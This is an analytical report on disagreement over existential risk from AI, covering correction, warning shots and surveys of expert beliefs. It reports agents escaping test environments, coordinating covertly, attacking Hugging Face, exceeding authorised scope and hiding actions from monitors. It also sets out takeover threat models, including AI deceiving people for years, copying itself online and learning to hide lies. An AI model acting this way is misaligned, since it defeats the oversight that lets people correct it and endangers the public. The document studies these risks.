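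Researchers could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. If it speeds up both about equally, safety research need not fall behind during a fast takeoff. But if AI makes capabilities research five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, ten years' worth of capabilities progress would take two years, and safety researchers would do only four years' worth of work in that time.

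## Could a mistake be corrected in time?

Even if safety research falls behind and somebody deploys a misaligned AI, people may still notice and stop it before they lose control. Two of Carlsmith's premises depend on whether they do. People could stop the AI before it causes a high-impact failure, meaning a trillion dollars of damage, or after that but before it disempowers humanity. Multiplying a reviewer's probabilities for these two premises gives that reviewer's estimate of the chance that people fail both times, if the earlier premises hold.

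| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Correction fails both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% |

Anonymous 1, the software engineer, and Aschenbrenner reach similar estimates from nearly opposite views. The engineer expects people to act on early warnings but gives them little chance once serious damage has begun. Aschenbrenner expects serious damage and thinks people would then fight back successfully. Small early incidents can therefore test the engineer's view much better than Aschenbrenner's.

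The combined probability of the earlier premises is multiplied by this figure. Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 20.8%. With the engineer's view of correction, that becomes a 1.9% chance of permanent disempowerment, and with Kokotajlo's it becomes 18%. Smaller differences over correction also change the total. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah put the risk from Carlsmith's argument at 3%, later adjusted to about 4%, and said he was below 5% mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies.

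Whether a mistake could be corrected in time also depends on three other disputed factors. Takeoff speed affects how long people have between the first clear failure and one they can't survive. If an AI could easily gain a decisive strategic advantage, noticing the problem might not be enough. And people have to use their time well, which depends on the competence that Soares treats as a common cause. Moderate disagreements about all three can therefore multiply into a large one about correction.

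### Aschenbrenner's case for correction

In his 2021 review for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner described society as a collection of depraved agents that keep one another in check. He gave China as an example of a powerful agent with bad aims, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. China worried him, but he thought competition was generally very good at restraining such agents. He saw no reason to expect competition to work less well with AI, because an APS system would arrive in a world already full of other advanced AI.

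He expected specialised AI to defend computer networks, which would make it hard for a rogue system to seize infrastructure or weapons by hacking. People could also tell one AI to counter another's attacks or disinformation. After a frightening failure, they might ban the most dangerous systems and use safer ones to work on alignment.

Aschenbrenner thought control of computing power would be especially useful because chips and data centres are physical. If a rogue system started causing havoc, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the data centres.

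Carlsmith replied that most of the computing goes into training a system, so once trained, it might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's chips. It could buy or steal access to chips, or persuade people to provide it. Governments might not be sure enough of the danger to bomb a data centre, especially one that belonged to a powerful company or another country. He also doubted that people could safely tell one misaligned system to fight another. They would need to control its incentives, which is close to the alignment problem, and they would be tempted to give it more resources to help it win.

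Aschenbrenner considered deception the most compelling objection to his view. AI systems could seem harmless for ten years while people put them in charge of everything, including the military, and then take over. But he found it implausible that many different systems would all deceive people from the start, or that rival countries would give similar systems control of their armed forces.

Carlsmith thought AI would take much of its power rather than be given it by people. A system might copy itself onto the internet, earn money secretly and improve its abilities. People might never get rid of it and might have to live with it alongside the world's other problems.

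Aschenbrenner also argued that people would try hardest to stop the worst systems, so any that got through would probably be only slightly misaligned. His example was an AI that maximised economic output, properly understood, but neglected opera. This is partly why he gave the catastrophe premise a probability of only 50%. The argument works if people lose control mainly because they don't mind losing it. Carlsmith expected that in most such cases they would mind very much but be unable to prevent it. People's failure to correct the AI would then be little evidence of how bad its objectives were.

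### Could one system overpower everyone?

Soares's thinking about advanced AI centres on decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith asked whether he was imagining a system that could kill everyone fairly easily even while the rest of the world was also improving its AI and its defences. Carlsmith suspected that much of their disagreement was about this, and asked how Soares's pessimism would change if such an advantage were harder to gain.

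A developer can gain a decisive advantage even if its rivals keep improving. Suppose it has a six-month lead and AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every four months. The leader's AI is then about 2.8 times as capable as its rivals', and stays that way if everyone keeps the same pace. Now suppose AI takes over the research and capability doubles every half-month. Once that pace has lasted six months, the same lead covers twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. The rivals are still only six months behind, but that might be far too late to prevent a decisive advantage.

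Those figures measure AI capability, and turning it into power could still take factories, experiments and time. Carlsmith accepted that anyone who expects one system to take over the world has to explain why no person or institution has yet done so. He thought they could answer that technology might advance much faster than it ever has, and that power has become more centralised over time. These answers make a takeover by one system plausible, though it depends heavily on a fast takeoff.

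There may also be fewer rivals than Aschenbrenner assumed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running about a million copies of one to three leading AIs. He counted this as roughly ten minds making almost every decision, because copies of the same AI would share values. Millions of copies would then check one another much less than millions of people do.

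Carlsmith's main concern doesn't require one AI system to defeat the rest. He described a world of powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They compete and keep one another in check, but humans are too weak to compete with any of them. He thought misalignment could easily be widespread without any conspiracy, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, anyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

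Competition therefore helps only if humans and the tools they control remain strong enough to compete. They could do so with aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind. Otherwise they would have to rely on advantages such as existing armies, control of chips and useful work from systems they don't fully trust. Carlsmith thought these would be a temporary fix at best. That could still be enough if it lasted until researchers solved alignment. He also found it somewhat reassuring that, in a slower takeoff, misaligned systems might bargain with humans and one another instead of forming a single bloc.

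### Will people get enough warnings?

Soares and Kokotajlo doubt that warning shots will save people. Soares expects few failures to be both enormous and survivable, because he thinks AI abilities will increase in jumps. Kokotajlo argued in his review that many people's optimism depends on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways.

In his report, Carlsmith expected some warnings because weak systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them. But a system that understands enough to seek power may need to understand only a little more to avoid getting caught. The period of obvious misbehaviour could then be short, even if AI improves gradually. Later systems might look safer because developers have solved the problem or because the systems hide it better.

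Corrections can also be superficial. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Even if everyone recognises the problem, the most careless developers may continue, which pressures the careful ones to do the same.

Soares also expects institutions to fail to act on the warnings they get. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. A small group of academics defends that research, while AI has enormous businesses behind it. He expected people to dismiss an AI disaster by saying the system made the mistake only because it was too stupid.

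Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. Authorities halted a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although he thought such trials could have made vaccines available six months or more sooner. If governments were that cautious about vaccines during an emergency, he expected them to be cautious about dangerous AI.

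Both can be right about COVID-19. Regulators could already stop a vaccine and would be blamed for its side effects, whereas nobody could stop risky research everywhere, and nobody has established that such research caused the pandemic. The response to AI is more likely to resemble the vaccine case if an authority can halt an AI system and people can trace the harm to that system.

Carlsmith found Soares's example fairly compelling, but he also cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that turned many people against nuclear power. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before the world stopped it by shutting down the internet. He could easily picture research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. But countries could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, and they might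 lose much more by giving up advanced AI.

The number of warnings and the quality of the response can be combined in a simple model. If people get *k* survivable warnings and each independently has a chance *q* of leading them to solve the problem, then:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each warning has a 30% chance of success, five warnings give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Soares thinks both *k* and *q* are small. But even with optimistic values, the formula overstates the chance of success, because institutions that waste one warning are more likely to waste the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions can learn, in which case each warning works 60% of the time, and a 50% chance that they never will. One warning still has a 30% chance of working, but five now give only a 49% chance. If the first two fail, the chance that institutions can learn falls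 from 50% to about 14%. The first few responses to AI incidents are therefore worth studying, even if the incidents do little damage.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability gained unauthorised access to the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, a far more limited goal than taking over the world.

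According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. People did correct the problem, and the week's delay was survivable with these agents, but a similar delay might not be with much more capable ones.

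Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta models had also escaped their test environments, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. Failures at three competing companies support Carlsmith's view that misalignment can be widespread without any conspiracy. The July attack also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that many AIs would find it hard to act together, although its agents all came from one developer, so they aren't good evidence about whether rivals' systems would.

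### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI paused some of its training and, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

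OpenAI then built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in public products. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but a developer that designs a test around a known failure may fix only that failure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than earlier models' did, which makes it harder to audit.

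The improvement didn't carry over reliably to the next model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The tests may have differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Cancelling the release was still a correction made before the public could use the model.

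In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company paused training again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found some, and the company fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. Aschenbrenner expected this kind of help from AI, but the search also showed that agents could still escape.

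Two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the July attack was far from the only incident. On 23 November, MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI was releasing a version of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

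Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). But in February it had weakened its commitment to pause, as Transformer describes in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Anthropic had previously pledged to stop development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competitive pressure is greatest when nobody has such a lead, so the pledge no longer applies when it would matter most.

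Governments did less. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. Semafor described the first American bill to pause AI development as largely symbolic.

Governments have added some binding rules on AI and delayed others. New York's RAISE Act for advanced AI models takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

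### Did the warnings work?

An optimist can point out that companies stopped valuable work because of these incidents, even though the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. The companies investigated, published embarrassing findings and kept a model off the market. Soares's prediction that even a major disaster would barely slow research looks too pessimistic about companies' willingness to stop, at least briefly.

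A pessimist can answer that the companies chose when to stop and when they had done enough. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and further releases followed within two months. Short pauses may suit small incidents, but they don't show that anyone would accept a long one. Kokotajlo's standard is much higher. The host of a Lawfare podcast about his scenario *AI 2040* described a future in which the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research to avoid racing each other.

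The pessimistic reading seems better supported for governments, while the evidence on companies is mixed. It would be strong evidence for the optimists if a company kept a pause going for months while a competitor overtook it, or if a government forced an unwilling developer to stop. If METR and Redwood could independently confirm that the fixes worked, and the next models then stayed within their limits on tests their developers hadn't seen, it would be much harder to call the corrections superficial. If the same failures recurred after each promised fix, that would favour the pessimists.

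A fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either less misbehaviour or worse detection. If 100 incidents occur, monitors that catch 90% of them will record about 90, while monitors that catch 10% will record about ten. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by telling agents to misbehave secretly and counting how often monitors notice. That estimate may be too high if future systems are better at hiding than the agents in the test.

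Small incidents are also weak evidence about whether people could stop a system capable of resisting them. Suppose a forecaster considers two claims equally likely. The first is that people will be able to correct every misaligned system they build, and the second is that they will be able to correct only weak ones. Under both claims, people would probably contain the agents of 2026. If the chance of containment is 95% under the first claim and 90% under the second, successful containment raises the first claim's probability only from 50% to 51%. A failure would lower it to 33%.

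Stronger evidence would have to come from more capable systems. Developers could give such a system a realistic opportunity to resist shutdown inside a contained environment, and see whether it tries and how far it gets. But they would first need an environment the system can't escape, and a system capable enough to make the test informative might recognise that it is being tested.

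## Do people's answers move together for good reasons?

Among Carlsmith's reviewers, those who expected alignment to be hard also tended to expect that nobody would stop a misaligned AI in time. They may have seen a real connection between the two. But they may also have started with a general sense that AI will end badly and answered both questions to match.

### The general factor of doom

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2022) suspected that the second explanation is common. He suggested that people first decide, perhaps only vaguely, how bad the future looks, and then use this "general factor of doom" to answer specific questions. He thought they should instead answer the specific questions separately and build their overall judgment from the answers.

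Heninger got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit warming were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. He would have expected them to be more supportive of other options. He guessed that they were expressing the same pessimism about everything.

Comments under Heninger's post weaken this example. An expert may oppose geoengineering without predicting that it will fail, perhaps because they want emissions cut and see geoengineering as a rival to that policy. One commenter also quoted the survey's suggestion that support will grow as more experts see or expect damage in their own countries. General pessimism wouldn't explain why expecting damage at home makes experts more favourable to geoengineering.

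Heninger proposed testing for a general factor by asking people several questions that all concern bad news but have no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the answers were all correlated, that would be evidence of a general factor.

For AI, he listed nine questions:

- how soon somebody will develop AGI
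- how abrupt takeoff will be
- how fragile good values are, or whether two similar ethical systems would be similarly good
- how hard it is to teach an AI values
- how hard it is to make an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones
- how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment
- how hard it is to design good governance for AI research
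- how hard it is to implement and enforce it

If each of the nine questions has a hopeful and a gloomy answer, there are 512 possible combinations. Heninger suggested picking one at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits it. If this works for many of the combinations, it would be odd for most people to expect futures that are good or bad in nearly every respect.

He admitted that he had no good evidence that people do this, only a vague impression that many people's answers are correlated. He also checked three pairs of answers in an AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, and they didn't look correlated. The pairs compared timelines with the speed of later progress and with extinction. Many people think these should be linked, so the result is also a problem for his critics. But he couldn't tell whether the respondents had detailed models of the future or no model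 at all, and he doubted that he could learn much about AI safety researchers from the survey.

### Which beliefs belong together?

Kokotajlo, one of those people, wrote in reply to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speed and total risk should be heavily correlated, for causal reasons such as having less time to prepare. He was surprised that people's answers weren't more correlated.

The commenter leogao said their answers were correlated because they came from one underlying model, and most of the nine questions were different ways of asking about it. They expected fast takeoff, thought corrigibility and enforcement would be hard, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if alignment went unsolved. But they didn't expect teaching an AGI values to be hard, and they thought designing good governance would be relatively easy, leaving enforcement aside. General pessimism would have made those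 two answers bleak as well, although leogao had just read a post warning against uniform answers, which may have influenced them.

Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, separated the beliefs that one picture of AGI can explain from those it can't. In this picture, researchers who continue along current lines will arrive at AGI by default and with little warning. Someone who accepts it has reason to expect short timelines, fast takeoff, difficult alignment and poor coordination. Korzekwa couldn't see why they should also believe that:

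- warning shots will produce no positive change in behaviour at all
- someone will certainly put huge resources into AGI, even against a serious effort to prevent it
- narrow AI has basically no strategic importance
- the cost of computing will almost certainly keep falling on or near its past trend

Kokotajlo basically agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and that researchers should test how strong the correlation is in practice. The belief that computing costs will fall is a weak test, since it may be part of why someone has short timelines. The belief about warnings is a better test, because a fast takeoff could make a response come too late but isn't a reason to think nobody will respond.

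Korzekwa suggested that a broader belief, that AI, institutions and civilisations are all hard to align, could explain some of the second list. It might, but the broader such a belief is, the harder it is to distinguish from general pessimism. Someone who holds it should at least be able to say which institutions will fail and what evidence would show otherwise.

Optimists may also combine beliefs that don't have to go together. AI Impacts earlier interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, and all five seemed to expect progress without a discontinuity. Three of them were also optimistic partly because they thought people would fix problems as they arose. Gradual progress gives people time to fix problems, but they also need the will to do it properly, which depends more on incentives and institutions than on the pace of progress.

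### How much should answers differ?

To test for a general factor, researchers need to compare how far people's answers move together with how far their own reasoning justifies it. Let *a* be a person's credence in claim A. Let *b₁* be their credence in claim B if A is true, and *b₀* their credence in B if A is false. Then:

P(B) = b₀ + a × (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose Ines and Omar both think there is a 60% chance that governments will ignore every warning if AGI arrives before 2035, and a 50% chance if it arrives later. Ines thinks AGI is 90% likely to arrive before 2035, and Omar thinks it is 20% likely. Given these beliefs, Ines should put the overall chance that governments ignore every warning at 59%, and Omar should put it at 52%. If they instead say 95% and 20%, their different timelines explain only seven points of the 75-point gap.

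The other 68 points might come from mood. But Ines and Omar might also realise, when asked to reconsider, that they disagree about governments no matter when AGI arrives. That would leave open why people who expect AGI soon also distrust governments. The cause could be another shared reason, temperament or the people they listen to.

A correlation coefficient wouldn't be enough for this test. If everyone in a group accepted the 60% and 50% figures and differed only about timelines, their two answers would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though no two people's answers about governments could differ by more than ten points.

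The way researchers recruit people can also create or hide a correlation. Suppose people give either a gloomy or a hopeful answer to each of four unrelated questions, and all 16 combinations are equally common. A researcher who recruits only people with at least three gloomy answers or at least three hopeful ones will find a correlation of 0.2 between any two questions. If she recruits only people with at least three gloomy answers, the correlation will be −0.25, because anyone in that group with one hopeful answer must have given gloomy answers to the other three questions.

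Heninger wanted someone to survey AI safety researchers. If most of them entered the field because they already thought the total risk was high, the survey could miss a real general factor. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* similarly pointed out that survey results may not generalise beyond the group surveyed. For example, most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but that doesn't show that most philosophers are.

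### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the survey most similar to Heninger's, but with a broader sample. Its 111 respondents, about 10% of those invited, had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

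Field found that beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

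Good reasons could explain much of why people's answers move together. An AI without goals has no motive to resist being switched off, so anyone who believes AI will lack goals should think it more likely that people could switch it off. The links between answers are also fairly weak. Field drew the clusters from pairs of answers with correlations of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

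But the clusters could reflect who took part. On average, the AI safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, while academics rated it 3.27. For the statement about turning AIs off, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93. Combining two groups that differ this much can produce correlations that don't exist within either group. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research, so they may also have influenced one another.

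People who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (keeping control of systems that become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

Field took this as a sign that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three that warned about advanced technology and a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, but the experiment can't settle which way the influence runs, because only 87 people got past this stage and reading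 one short text is very different from knowing the research.

The survey also provides little evidence about the links Kokotajlo defended. Respondents were asked when they thought we should build AGI, not when they expected it. The one statement about timing, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves concern.

### Where opposing arguments diverge

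Agreement ratings don't show how people reached their views, so Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked at arguments instead. In *Why They Disagree*, they used several language models to extract conclusions and premises from Lex Fridman podcast interviews between 2018 and March 2026. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by different speakers and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions.

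The models looked for the premises on which each pair clashed. They called a clash a root if it didn't depend on any other, and derivative if resolving a root would also resolve it.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact (what is or was true) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
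| Evaluation (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5% | about 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots. The speakers stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them, and they disagreed about values even less often.

About a third of all the clashes were derivative, meaning that they followed from another disagreement. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risk, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently. Koçak and colleagues list seven clashes between them, and four follow from a single forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. The two men therefore have a good reason to be consistent on most of the list, but a survey that asked about all seven would find them on opposite sides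 every time, which might look like a general factor.

This is the best evidence here that good reasons could connect people's answers, but it doesn't show that those reasons produced the answers. Koçak and colleagues studied what people said and make no claim about why. A naturally gloomy person can reach a conclusion first and build a coherent argument for it afterwards, and someone who defers to a group can repeat that group's argument. One host also chose all the guests. The 7,526 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they provide much less independent evidence than 7,526 separate observations would. Human reviewers checked how well the models extracted the arguments, but the models assigned the labels that matter most here, root and derivative.

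### What months of debate changed

If people hold their views for reasons, a better argument should sometimes change those views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

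In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources.

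Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

Failing to persuade each other doesn't show that either group was relying on mood. Each group could summarise the other's case well. Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described some change in belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

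The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

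Answering twenty such questions wouldn't necessarily close the whole gap. If several of the answers depend on the same fact, the first will provide much of the information the others would have added. The institute didn't measure how the questions were correlated, and lists this among the problems for future research.

The two groups differed in the same direction on four main issues. The concerned participants expected AI to far exceed human abilities sooner, to develop dangerous goals more often and to find it easier to kill everyone, and they expected society to respond worse. This pattern may not reflect a general factor, because the institute recruited people for their disagreement about the total risk. The example with four questions shows that choosing people this way can produce such a pattern by itself.

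The answers on which the groups nearly agreed are more informative. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, so the sceptics weren't simply optimistic about AI. The groups differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

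The sceptics seem to share a belief that the world changes slowly, rather than an optimistic temperament. That belief is a reason for their answers, and it could affect several of them at once. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary pointed out that this might be special pleading unless they reason the same way about other subjects, which the project didn't test.

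One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which also suggests some deference. Following well-informed peers can be sensible, because they may have noticed something important. But if everyone in a group does it, their agreement provides much less independent evidence than it seems to.

Some of the tournament's early questions have now been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models, the specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. This is a reason to trust the specialists more on the pace of AI,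 though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. It is much weaker evidence that the specialists are right about alignment or correction, unless all their answers come from the same insight.

### What the 2026 forecasts add

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 that directly measure one of the disputed links. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

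Optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This supports Kokotajlo's view that people have good reason to link speed and risk. But the median expert's risk estimate given rapid progress is only five times the estimate given slow progress. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. The comparison is rough because the two projects defined catastrophe differently, but beliefs about speed can't explain a gap that wide unless the concerned group thinks speed matters far more than the median expert does.

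An earlier round of the survey suggests that new evidence may change minds more than debate does. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Both groups may have been responding to the same new AI systems, although a change in the public mood about AI could have had a similar effect.

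The survey also has answers that don't fit a single scale from hopeful to gloomy:

| Group | Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (median) | Share expecting AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 69.8% |
| Experts | 62% | 57.5% |
| Public | 35% | 42.0% |

The superforecasters were the most likely to expect a major harm event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and were also the most positive about AI overall. The public was the least likely to expect one and the least positive. If a general factor of doom explained the differences between these groups, the group most likely to expect harm should have been the least positive. The factor could still operate within each group, where a gloomy expert might give gloomier answers than other experts to every question. To find out, researchers would need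 to compare each person's answers to unrelated questions. They would also need to ask how likely each person thinks one outcome is if another happens, because these conditional credences could justify a link between the answers.
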